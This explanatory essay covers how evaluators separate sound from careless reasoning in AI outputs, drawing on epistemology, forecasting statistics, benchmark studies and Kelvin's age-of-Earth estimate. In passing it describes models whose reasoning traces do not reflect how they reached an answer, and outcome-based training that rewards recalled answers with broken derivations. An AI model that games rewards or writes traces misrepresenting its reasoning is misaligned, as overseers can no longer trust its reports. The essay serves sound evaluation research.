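# Telling Wrong Conclusions from Poor Reasoning When Judging AI Outputs

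## Why a false conclusion can come from good reasoning

When an AI system answers a scientific question, an evaluator can judge whether its conclusion is true and whether its reasoning handles the available evidence well. The two judgements can differ because scientific evidence is usually incomplete and sometimes supports a false conclusion. The difference matters most when no one will know for years whether the conclusion is true, because until then an evaluator can judge only the reasoning.

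Suppose a research group asks two AI systems whether a new diabetes drug will beat a placebo in a large trial whose results are due in two years. System A finds the only pilot trial, which went well, looks up how often drugs at this stage succeed, and gives the drug a 73% chance of working. System B finds the same pilot trial but mixes up the drug and placebo columns in the results table, and gives the drug a 93% chance of failing. Two years later, the results show that the drug did no better than the placebo, which System B had predicted because it misread the table.

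| | Conclusion true | Conclusion false |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Success that the evidence supported | Well-reasoned error (System A) |
| **Careless reasoning** | Lucky success (System B) | Error that better reasoning might have avoided |

If the drug had worked, both systems would be in the other column of this table, even though their reasoning would be the same. Reasoning is sound when its conclusion and stated confidence fit the evidence that was available. It is careless when the system ignores, misreads, double-counts or fails to look for available evidence. Evaluators set an evidence cut-off date to define what was available. They withhold anything published later from the system and ignore it themselves when they judge the answer. System A's reasoning was sound by that standard, and its answer of 73% already allowed for a 27% chance that the trial would fail.

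"Sound" has a stricter meaning in logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A sound argument in this sense therefore always has a true conclusion. System A's argument is not deductive, because a good pilot trial makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Logic also has lucky successes, in which an invalid argument has a true conclusion. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the premises are that all popes live at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there, and the conclusion is that he is a pope. Each statement is true, but the argument is invalid because the same reasoning would also lead to the conclusion that a Swiss Guard living there is a pope.

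The logician's sense of good reasoning explains why school-style problems are a poor place to look for well-reasoned errors. When the question supplies every fact and the answer follows by calculation, a wrong answer means there was a mistake in the working. A well-reasoned error in the full sense can occur only when the evidence leaves room for doubt.

### Traces, judges and grades

An evaluator sees an AI system's reasoning mostly through its reasoning trace, the written steps that a model produces before or with its answer. System B's trace would include the line where it reads the placebo figure as the drug's. Outcome-based grading scores only the final answer, so System B passes and System A fails. Process-based grading scores the steps or the use of evidence, so System B loses marks for swapping the columns. The grader may be a person, a program, or an AI judge, which is a language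 model that grades another model's output. An AI judge could, for instance, compare System B's figures with the published table. A process reward model is a more specialised grader that developers train to score each step of a solution.

A reasoning trace may not show what caused the answer. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithful traces from valid ones. A trace is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A model can write a valid trace for an answer it reached some other way, and it can also faithfully report reasoning that is wrong. To assess validity, Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic or replaying a tool call, and they treat an AI judge's scores against a written rubric as weaker evidence.

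Language models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty derivations and wrong answers through largely correct ones. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on engineering problems built from 150 templates, using a program to compute every intermediate quantity along with the answer. Depending on the model, between 0.6% and 23.2% of correct answers contained a displayed calculation that did not follow from its own numbers. Engineers reviewed 189 of these flagged cases and confirmed 171 as real errors. The wrong answers of the four lowest-scoring models still stated about half of the correct intermediate quantities, and up to a quarter of those wrong answers reached every intermediate quantity before missing the final answer. These last cases are close to well-reasoned errors, but they still contain a mistake.

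It is harder to say how common lucky successes are. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyzed 10,734 traces from three small models and found that 50% to 69% of correct answers had flawed reasoning, defined as a score below 0.8 on the paper's own scale. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that right answers by invalid reasoning were extremely rare in mathematics for every model tested, and became frequent only when models had to pick the better of two responses. The paper's explanation is that bad reasoning will seldom reach the right answer to a mathematics problem because there are so many possible answers, while a guess between two responses has a 50% chance of being right.

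That explanation covers guessing but not memory. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined "miracle steps", where a correct answer appears without following from the written steps, in solutions to competition problems whose answers are too varied to guess. When the models had to answer without any working, the right answer was among their top candidates for 83% of the problems with a miracle step. The low figure for mathematics also came from an AI judge, and *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to overlook flawed mathematical reasoning when the answer is right, a machine version of outcome bias. The true rate in mathematics is therefore probably higher than "extremely rare" but, for current models, probably well below the small models' 50%.

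### Confidence as part of the answer

System A's answer included a number, and an evaluator has to judge that number too. Probability here means a degree of belief: a probability of 50% that the drug works expresses the same uncertainty as a bet on a fair coin. Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move such a belief. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

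*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose one in four drugs at this stage goes on to succeed, so the odds before the pilot trial are 1 to 3. Suppose also that 80% of drugs that work do well in a pilot trial, and 10% of drugs that do not work do well by chance. The likelihood ratio is then 80/10 = 8, so the new odds are 8 to 3, and the probability that the drug works is 8/11, or 73%.

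System B could have used the same rule without any arithmetic errors. It misread the pilot trial as a failure, and a failed pilot has a likelihood ratio of 20/90, or about 0.22. Odds of 1 to 3 then fall to 2 to 27, which gives the drug a 7% chance. System B was careless only in reading the table, so a grader who checked only the math would have passed it. Double-counting is just as easy to miss. A system that treated a press release about the pilot trial as a second, independent trial would multiply the odds by 8 again and report 96%.

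Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If System A is well calibrated, about 73 of every 100 claims it rates 73% likely come true. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. On the diabetes drug, System A scores 0.73² = 0.53 and System B scores 0.07² = 0.005. The careless system can therefore score about a hundred times better on a single question.

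### Fit to the evidence, or a method that tends to work

Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that an attitude towards a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement) is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. For example, nobody has evidence on whether the number of ducks in the world is even, so suspending judgement is the justified response. Feldman and Conee also deny that someone who recklessly believes an unsupported claim is justified, even if the claim happens to be true. System B differs in that it had evidence and misread it, but on this view its conclusion was also unjustified.

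Good reasoning requires basing a belief on good evidence, not just having that evidence. Feldman and Conee discuss Alfred, who has strong evidence for a claim but believes it because he likes the sound of the sentence. They count his belief as justified because it fits his evidence, but not as well-founded, because he doesn't hold it on the basis of that evidence. A model is in Alfred's position if its tidy reasoning trace had no influence on its answer.

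For judging AI outputs, evidentialism is too lenient about evidence the reasoner missed. Hilary Kornblith described a headstrong young physicist so taken with his own theory that he fails to hear a senior colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith calls the physicist's continued belief unjustified. Feldman and Conee reply that if he really never heard the objection, his evidence has not changed and his belief is as justified as before; the fault is in his character. Swinburne (2011), in *Evidence*, uses "synchronic justification" for this narrower merit of having good grounds at the moment of believing, and distinguishes it from diachronic justification. The distinction may be fair for a person, but an AI system that has a search tool and does not run the obvious search has produced a worse answer, whatever one says about its character. Careless reasoning therefore has to include a failure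 to look.

Reliabilists judge whether a belief is justified by the process that produced it. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) observed that wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation tend to produce error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truth. He proposed that a belief is justified when it results from a reliable process, one that tends to yield true beliefs. Because the process does not have to be perfect, Goldman accepts that a justified belief can be false. He also accepts that reasoning cannot be expected to turn false premises into true conclusions, so he requires only that it mostly yield truths when its inputs are true. If a system reasons carefully from a paper with fabricated data, its reasoning can meet this requirement, but on Goldman's account its conclusion is fully justified only if its trust in the paper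 was also justified.

A reliabilist can judge a method by counting its right answers, since a long record of outcomes is direct evidence of how reliable the method is. This does not work for a single answer, because a success rate, such as producing truth 80% of the time, describes a way of reasoning that can be used repeatedly, not one use of it. Goldman's example of a lucky success is Nelson, who believes a very complex mathematical truth through utterly confused reasoning. The belief's truth does not help justify it, because the process behind it would go wrong most of the time.

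The standard objection is that it is unclear which type of answer to count when measuring reliability. System A's answer belongs to "answers by this model", "this model's medical forecasts" and "this model's forecasts about diabetes drugs after one pilot trial", and the success rate may differ in each. If the type is so narrow that it has one instance, the rate is 0% or 100% and depends only on whether that one answer was true. Feldman named this the single-case problem, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* reports no widely accepted way of choosing the right type. Anyone who quotes an AI system's track record has chosen a type, usually without defending the choice.

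Two imaginary cases show where the theories disagree. In one, a demon deceives people's senses so that they have the same experiences as everyone else but are nearly always wrong. Their beliefs seem as justified as ours, which suggests that justification does not require reliability. In the other, due to Laurence BonJour, a clairvoyant's reliable power produces the true belief that the President is in New York, but the clairvoyant has no evidence for the belief or the power. Feldman and Conee say that this belief is not well-founded, and some reliabilists agree and amend their theory accordingly. A model that predicts well but can give no grounds for its predictions resembles the clairvoyant. Its track record may give the user excellent grounds for trusting it, but its answer contains no reasoning to grade.

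An evaluator judging a single answer whose outcome is unknown has little choice but to apply the evidentialist test. But that test also depends on past outcomes, as its rival does. In the drug example, the figures of 80% and 10% determine how much confidence the pilot trial justifies, and they could only come from counting how earlier drugs fared.

### True by luck

Even the best cell of the table, sound reasoning with a true conclusion, includes some lucky cases. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, imagined that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either fact. His belief is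 true and justified, but hardly anyone would say that he knows it, because its truth has nothing to do with his reasons.

The same thing can happen in science. Suppose the diabetes drug does work, but the laboratory that ran the pilot trial mixed up its samples, and the good result came from a different compound. System A's forecast would be well reasoned and true, but the evidence it cited would have nothing to do with why it was true. An evaluator should still give System A full marks if nobody could have known about the mix-up, but a scientist who wants to build on the pilot trial needs to know about it.

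Other kinds of luck do no harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes Mylan Engel's distinction between luck in having the evidence and luck in being right given the evidence. A bank teller who glances up just as a robber's mask slips, and recognises the bank's president, is lucky to have seen the face, but the conclusion is not lucky given what the teller saw. A card player who correctly guesses the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck because he likes jacks has only the second kind of luck. A model that happens to find the decisive paper in its first search is like the teller, and an evaluator has no reason to mark it down for that.

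### Trust, correction and reward

A research group that has seen only the outcome of the diabetes trial would send its next question to System B. But the column swap led to the right answer this time because the pilot result happened to be misleading. On the figures above, success follows a good pilot result nearly three times as often as failure does, so the same mistake would usually produce a wrong answer.

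The right fix also depends on what went wrong. In a study by Gull and colleagues, three experts read 137 wrong answers from four models and traced most of them to calculation slips. The weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, made the most conceptual errors, such as using the wrong formula. Giving models the governing equations raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, partly because it ran out of space less often, but made little difference to the two stronger models in that test. One of those two, GPT-5.4 mini, whose errors were mostly slips, gained about 12 points with its reasoning mode on. A developer can't tell from a final score which fix to try. System A's reasoning needs no fix, but the failed trial is new evidence and should be added to the success rate that the system looks up next time.

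Developers also train models by rewarding some answers over others, and a reward strengthens whatever produced the answer. According to *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, outcome-based training in mathematics reinforces shortcuts because it rewards a recalled answer with a broken derivation as much as a real solution. On the diabetes question, rewarding only the outcome would favour the misreading of a table over System A's correct reading.

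## What one right or wrong answer reveals about the reasoning

When the diabetes trial ends, the research group will learn only a little about how each system reasons. Suppose the group has a third system, System C, and considers it equally likely to be a sound reasoner or a careless one. On yes-or-no questions like this one, a sound reasoner is right only 70% of the time because the evidence is sometimes misleading, and a careless reasoner is right 55% of the time.

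If 100 systems that reason soundly and 100 that reason carelessly each answer one such question, about 70 of the sound systems and 55 of the careless ones get it right. The sound systems therefore give 70 of the 125 right answers, or 56%, and 30 of the 75 wrong answers, or 40%. So one right answer raises the probability that System C is sound from 50% to 56%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 40%.

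Bayes' rule gives the same figures and also covers longer records. A right answer has a likelihood ratio of 70/55, or 1.27, and a wrong answer has a likelihood ratio of 30/45, or 0.67. Each answer multiplies the odds by one of these numbers. If System C gets seven out of ten questions right, the odds that it is sound are 1.27⁷ × 0.67³, or about 1.6 to 1, which is a probability of 62%. There is still a 38% chance that System C is careless, even though seven out of ten is what a sound reasoner should score on average.

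### How many answers it takes

To do better, the group could set System C an exam with a pass mark. It wants a careless system to have at most a 5% chance of passing (a one-sided 5% test) and a sound system to have an 80% chance (80% power). A formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, which the US standards institute published for manufacturers checking their defect rates, gives the number of questions, N:

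*N = ((1.645 × √(0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842 × √(0.70 × 0.30)) / 0.15)² = 64.4*

The two square roots are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result, one for a careless system and one for a sound system. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and 20% lie more than 0.842 below it. The 0.15 is the gap between the two success rates. Rounded up, the result is 65 questions. The pass mark is 43, which falls between the average scores of about 36 right answers for a careless system and 45 or 46 for a sound one. NIST also gives a correction for right answers coming in whole numbers, which raises the total to 72 questions.

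The number of questions needed grows quickly as the gap between success rates narrows. Telling a 60% success rate from 55% takes about 606 questions, because a gap one third as wide needs roughly nine times as many. The formula assumes that the group already knows the careless success rate. If it must estimate and compare two systems' rates, it needs about 128 questions per system for the wider gap.

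The questions also have to be independent. Suppose the 65 questions come in 13 groups of five, and every question in a group depends on the same pilot trial. If that trial was misleading, a sound system may get all five wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers in the same group, the exam provides only as much information as 65 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 22, independent questions. Collecting several answers to one question causes the same problem. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three models each solve 79 physics questions, which produced 237 solutions. They estimated their margins of error by resampling whole questions, because the three solutions to a question share its difficulty.

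Luck still affects the results when forecasters are scored on stated probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always 10 percentage points off. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. The perfect forecaster says 50% and gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.25 each time. The other forecaster says 60% and scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it does not, for an average of 0.26. The error raises the average score by 0.01, while luck moves the score on each question by 0.10 in either direction. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400.

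*The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes on the order of 100 questions to reliably separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, needed nine months to build up records of that length. In a simulation in Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a standard significance test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time, even with 100 independent questions. A hundred questions may therefore be enough to pick out exceptional forecasters but are too few to rank good ones.

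### Picking the best record

These calculations assume that the group chose System C before seeing its record. Choosing a system because of its record is riskier. A system that guesses has a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of getting five yes-or-no predictions right. Among 100 such systems, about three will have perfect records, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will.

Even when the group includes some sound reasoners, a perfect record may be more likely to come from a guesser. Suppose 10 of the 100 are sound reasoners who are right 70% of the time and the other 90 are guessing. Each sound reasoner has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of a perfect record, so on average sound reasoners will produce 1.7 perfect records and guessers 2.8.

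AI developers can run into this problem when, for example, they try many prompts or model versions and report the best score. Something similar can happen inside a single system that generates many candidate answers and selects one. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, note that a gain in accuracy may come from better reasoning or just from more chances to generate and select candidates. They want developers to report how much searching and sampling went into a score.

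MacKay won a prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup, held by the mathematics department at York, with an average score 0.002 better than the runner-up's. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster if the margin is over 0.02, so this win was probably luck. Winner-takes-all prizes make winning an even weaker sign of skill, because players who are second or third near the end have a reason to exaggerate their probabilities when an honest forecast is unlikely to move them into first place.

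In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated forecasting tournaments with many entrants of varying accuracy. The more accurate of two forecasters will probably win a head-to-head comparison, but the winner of a large tournament is less likely than one would expect to be among the most accurate few.

The obvious remedy is to test the winner again on new questions. A guesser who got five out of five has a 1 in 32 chance of doing it again. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which used data from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, reports that very accurate forecasters tend to stay that way.

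### How often outcome and reasoning part ways

The 70% and 55% above are made up. Researchers studying real outputs have found that the answer is right and the reasoning wrong, or the reverse, anywhere from almost never to more than a third of the time.

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* found one of the highest rates of mismatch between answers and reasoning. In 38% of 480 evaluations, a model gave a right answer through flawed reasoning or a wrong answer despite sound understanding. The model attempted 160 tasks, three times each, from ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An AI judge then scored how well the model understood the concept, based only on its reasoning trace.

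That 38% combines both kinds of mismatch, so it doesn't measure how often a model succeeds by luck. It also includes the judge's own mistakes. Even if answers and reasoning always agreed, a judge that misgraded 15% of the traces would report a 15% mismatch rate.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule for each ConceptARC puzzle along with the answer. Human graders judged the rules, and the study considered correct and incorrect answers separately. For OpenAI's o3, about 27% of correct answers to puzzles in text form came with a rule that was wrong or relied on a pattern the puzzle's designers had not intended. The figure for people was about 7%, although the graders could not classify 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers.

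In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the least frequent colour codes and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour. This rule was odd, but it fitted all the examples, so the inference was not clearly careless. The 27% therefore probably overstates how often o3 reached the right answer through careless reasoning.

When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures of the grids, the mismatch was mostly reversed, with models stating the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. With Python tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Judging o3 by its grids alone would underestimate how well it understood the puzzles.

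Yeadon and colleagues took their physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer and an error, and 83 had a wrong answer. So 16% of the solutions with right answers (24 of 154) contained an error, but the count included any false step, whether or not it affected the answer. All 83 solutions with wrong answers also contained an error, so no wrong answer came from entirely sound reasoning.

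*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found almost no right answers backed by flawed reasoning on mathematics problems from MATH-500. Such answers were much more common when models had to pick the better of two responses from HelpSteer3 and explain the choice. Among right picks, the explanation was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained for this kind of judging. The paper graded explanations by their similarity to human ones, so a good criticism that the human graders had not thought of could count as a flaw.

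### What decides the rate

A simple model explains much of this variation. Take questions where sound reasoning always leads to the right answer, as in mathematics. Let *s* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and *g* the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the right answer anyway. Then:

*share of right answers that are lucky = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)*

If flawed reasoning amounts to a random guess, *g* is one divided by the number of possible answers. Difficulty matters because it lowers *s*.

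| Possible answers | Lucky share on easier questions (60% of attempts sound) | Lucky share on hard questions (10% of attempts sound) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 82% |
| 4 | 14% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 8% |

On HelpSteer3, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better response 82% of the time. If it guessed whenever its reasoning was flawed, its reasoning must have been sound 64% of the time, since 64% plus half of the remaining 36% is 82%. The formula then predicts that 22% of its right picks were lucky, close to the 26% that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the prediction is 24% and the measured figure is 34%, so guessing alone does not account for the result. Some of the gap may come from how the paper graded explanations.

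Developers of mathematics datasets often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Yeadon and colleagues likewise kept only physics questions that required an exact answer. Neither approach helps when a common mistake happens to produce the right number. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied 20,964 answers by school students to 15 mathematics questions. Only 343 (1.6%) were right answers with flawed reasoning, but 71% of those came from two questions.

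One of the two problems was (−8) − (−5). Some students reasoned that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the numbers are negative, so the answer must be −3. This is the right answer, but the same reasoning gives the wrong answer to (−5) − (−8). By contrast, almost nobody got 2y = 24 right by flawed reasoning. An evaluator can check for this in advance by working out whether the most common mistakes would give the right answer.

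Memory also raises *g*, as the miracle steps in competition mathematics showed, and *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes similar shortcuts on science benchmarks.

Another way to lower *g* is to test the same reasoning on several cases. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new ConceptARC-style tasks with ten test grids each. A shortcut that works on 60% of grids has only a 0.6% chance of passing ten independent tests. The best model they tested got 63% of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the tasks. Requiring ten out of ten also penalizes good reasoning, because a model that has the right rule but slips on 5% of grids will fail 40% of its tasks.

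### When outcomes are enough

There is a good case for grading outcomes alone, partly because it is faster. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that, in one step of a training run for a small model, it took 2 seconds to score the outcomes and 113 seconds to compare the explanations with human ones as well.

Graders also agree more about answers than about reasoning. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators independently marked the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step went wrong first. Checking for an exact answer also keeps style from affecting the grade, whereas a judge who reads the solution may be persuaded by a polished argument for a wrong answer.

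When students rarely reach right answers through wrong reasoning, looking for those cases may not be worth the effort. The best model that Imran and Bulathwela tested caught 84% of the students who were right for the wrong reasons, but it raised about four false alarms for every real case. A teacher who relied on it would mostly question students who had understood the problem.

Outcomes also measure whether the system gets things right, which is what many users care about most. Kim and Kim regard accuracy as a fundamental indicator of competence, though they want evaluators to collect other evidence as well. A careless system is unlikely to match a much better one by luck over hundreds of independent questions, and the evaluator can compare them without understanding how either works.

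This case depends on the answers being hard to guess or remember. If a careless system had only a 1% chance of being right, instead of 55%, a single success would raise the probability that System C is sound from 50% to 99%. The case also depends on the answer key being correct. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 of the physics questions and found 16 where the official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. On such questions, outcome-based grading marks a correct solution as wrong.

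The evaluator also needs enough independent questions, has to count all the results, not just the best ones, and should expect a good record to carry over only to similar questions. The diabetes question is a poor fit for outcome-based grading because a guess between its two possible answers has an even chance of being right, and the result will take two years. The group could ask about other trials at the same time, but it would need about 65 that did not depend on the same evidence.

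## Establishing what could have been known at the time

Before judging how well an AI system handled the evidence, an evaluator has to decide which evidence counts. This includes what the system had and what it could have found with reasonable effort, but not anything that appeared after the evidence cut-off. Suppose System D reads the pilot trial of the diabetes drug and forecasts success, but never checks the public trial registry, where a note shows that the patients' blood sugar rose again after six months. The evaluator can fault System D for missing the note, because one search would have found it, but not for missing a sample mix-up that the laboratory announced only a year later.

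"Reasonable effort" needs a definition, because an evaluator who knows the outcome can nearly always find some obscure document that pointed to it. One option is to set search limits in advance, such as the databases and number of searches a competent specialist would use, and have someone run those searches with the cut-off date applied. The evaluator can then compare the results, which the system could have found, with what its search log shows it did find.

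Some criticisms need no search, because they follow from facts the reasoner already has. It is hardest to tell when these could first have been made, since they tend to look obvious once somebody has made them.

### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the age of the Earth in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862). He assumed that the Earth was once molten, solidified at a high temperature and has cooled ever since by conduction, the slow spread of heat through a solid. In a body like that, the cool outer layer thickens with time, so the temperature rises more and more gently with depth. The steepness of the rise therefore gives the age:

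*age = T² / (π × κ × G²)*

*T* is the starting temperature relative to the surface, *G* is the rise in temperature per foot of depth, and *κ* measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took 7,000°F for *T*, 1°F per 50 feet for *G* and, from rocks near Edinburgh, about 400 square feet a year for *κ*. These values give an age of 98 million years. Kelvin admitted that scientists were "very ignorant" of how high temperatures affect the conductivity of rock, and allowed a range of 20 million to 400 million years.

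The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than ten times Kelvin's upper limit. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) explains that his mistake was to assume that heat moves through the deep Earth only by conduction. Even with the best modern values, his formula would give only 24 million to 96 million years. Kelvin's range allowed for errors in the formula's inputs, but not for the possibility that the formula did not apply.

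John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, saw this in 1894. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, then published his objection in *Nature* in 1895. If the deep interior is at least partly fluid, currents can carry heat up to the base of the crust and keep the rise in temperature with depth near the surface steep for far longer than conduction could. Perry found that, with a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a perfectly stirred interior, the measured rise was consistent with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

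Kelvin had reason to reject a fluid interior because the tides showed that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle were as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock might be rigid over short times and still flow over millions of years. Kelvin already knew that shoemaker's wax behaved this way. He liked to demonstrate it by putting corks under a layer of the wax and bullets on top. The wax seemed solid, but after a year the corks had risen through it and the bullets had sunk to the bottom. Perry mentioned this kind of wax in his argument, but according to American Scientist, Kelvin missed the point.

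Kelvin took seriously one part of Perry's objection, the suggestion that rock conducts heat better when it is hot. In his published reply, which appears in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, he cited new measurements of five kinds of rock. The conductivity of two barely changed with temperature, and the other three conducted less well when hot. His own first experiments on slate and sandstone were consistent with these results. In the reply, he answered the claim about conductivity well but did not discuss currents in the interior.

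Kelvin could have met that idea before Perry wrote to him. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace described it in *Our Molten Globe*, which appeared in a general magazine in November 1892. Wallace was explaining the work of Osmond Fisher, a clergyman and geologist who had calculated that the crust would have reached its present thickness in about eight million years if the molten layer beneath it were motionless. Geologists thought this far too short, so Fisher concluded that currents must be bringing up fresh heat and slowing the crust's growth. A journal article, *Rigidity Not to Be Relied Upon in Estimating the Earth's Age*, followed in June 1893.

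Meanwhile, Kelvin grew more certain. By the late 1890s he put the age between 20 million and 40 million years. New experiments gave him some grounds for a lower figure, because they showed that a typical basalt-like rock melts below 1,200°C, far below the 3,900°C (7,000°F) he had assumed in 1862. But better numbers could not resolve an objection to the formula. In *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth* (1899), the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin also challenged Kelvin's "very sure assumption" that the Earth's surface had once been white-hot liquid. He pointed out that Kelvin himself thought the Earth had almost certainly formed from meteorites falling together. The heat this produced would depend on how fast they fell, which nobody had worked out.

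| Criticism of Kelvin's estimate | When it was available to him | Does it count against him? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knew how well very hot rock conducts heat | 1862 | No, because he admitted it and widened his range |
| Currents in the deep Earth could slow the crust's cooling | In print by 1892 | Yes, from then on |
| Rock that is rigid for hours may flow over millions of years | Perry told him in 1894–95 | Yes, from then on |
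| The Earth may have formed too slowly to melt | It followed from his own view of how the Earth formed | Yes, against his later certainty |
| Radioactive rock produces heat | 1903 | No |

Adding radioactive heat (the last row) to Kelvin's calculation would hardly have changed his answer. As an article in American Scientist shows, conduction can draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so of the Earth in 100 million years. Many people still believe that the missing heat explains his mistake. An evaluator who accepted that explanation would excuse Kelvin for lacking a fact that made almost no difference and would overlook the objection he had actually received.

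Kelvin's estimate for the Sun is more defensible and close to a well-reasoned error. He calculated that gravity could have kept the Sun shining for no more than 100 million years, and gravity was the only plausible energy source then known. Physicists later discovered that the real source is nuclear fusion.

The verdict on Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age depends on the cut-off date. In 1862, he used the best measurements he had and was open about their limits, although he should have allowed some doubt about the conduction assumption. By 1895, he had received a specific objection to that assumption and had not answered it. His new, much lower figure used better measurements, but his reasoning was worse because he now had more evidence to account for.

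### Recreating a past date for an AI system

Historians had to reconstruct what Kelvin could have known, but an evaluator can control what an AI system could have known by asking about past events and letting the system see only documents from before a chosen date. The evaluator also already has the outcomes, instead of having to wait years.

In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from 345 questions with known answers. They took 97 from the prediction market Polymarket and generated the other 248 from news stories. Most are yes-or-no questions. More than half are about politics, culture or health, and only three are about science.

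Each question has a simulated forecast date, normally halfway between the day the question opened and the day it was settled. When the AI system searches the test's fixed collection of articles and events, a filter that Chi and colleagues call the Temporal Gateway hides everything dated after the forecast date. The system then gives an answer, a probability and its sources. In some versions it also draws a graph of the events it predicts will cause the outcome.

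The gateway cannot remove what a model learned in training. For each model, Chi and colleagues therefore excluded questions that opened before the model's knowledge cut-off, the date when its training data supposedly ends. They tested six models on 120 of the questions, and 525 model-question pairs remained after these exclusions.

| What the models could use | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 58.7% |
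| Memory and search up to the forecast date | 68.8% |
| The same, with a causal graph | 64.4% |
| The same, with a graph and a forecast date one day before the outcome | 74.7% |
| Live web access, with a graph | 88.8% |

The first two rows separate what the models already had from what they could have found. The ten-point gap between them shows roughly how much the models lost by not searching. The last two rows show the effect of evidence that nobody had at the original forecast date, which on the live web can include the outcome itself. Drawing a graph did not help the models choose the right answer. Chi and colleagues suggest that the models could identify relevant events but could not reliably turn them into a probability.

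Excluding questions that opened before a model's knowledge cut-off made a large difference for GPT-5.4, whose cut-off is August 2025. Using memory alone, it got 69.2% of all 120 questions right, but only 52.7% of the 55 that opened after its cut-off. It therefore got about 83% of the other 65 right. GPT-4o has a much earlier cut-off, so only two questions were excluded and its score barely changed.

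### How the outcome leaks into the test

Chi and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's higher score to memorised facts. Memorised outcomes are one form of leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the system. But the score gap is weak evidence of leakage, because the model may have done well on some questions by knowing the background rather than the outcome. For example, a question that opened in June 2025 and was settled in January 2026 would be excluded for GPT-5.4, although the outcome came after its training data ended.

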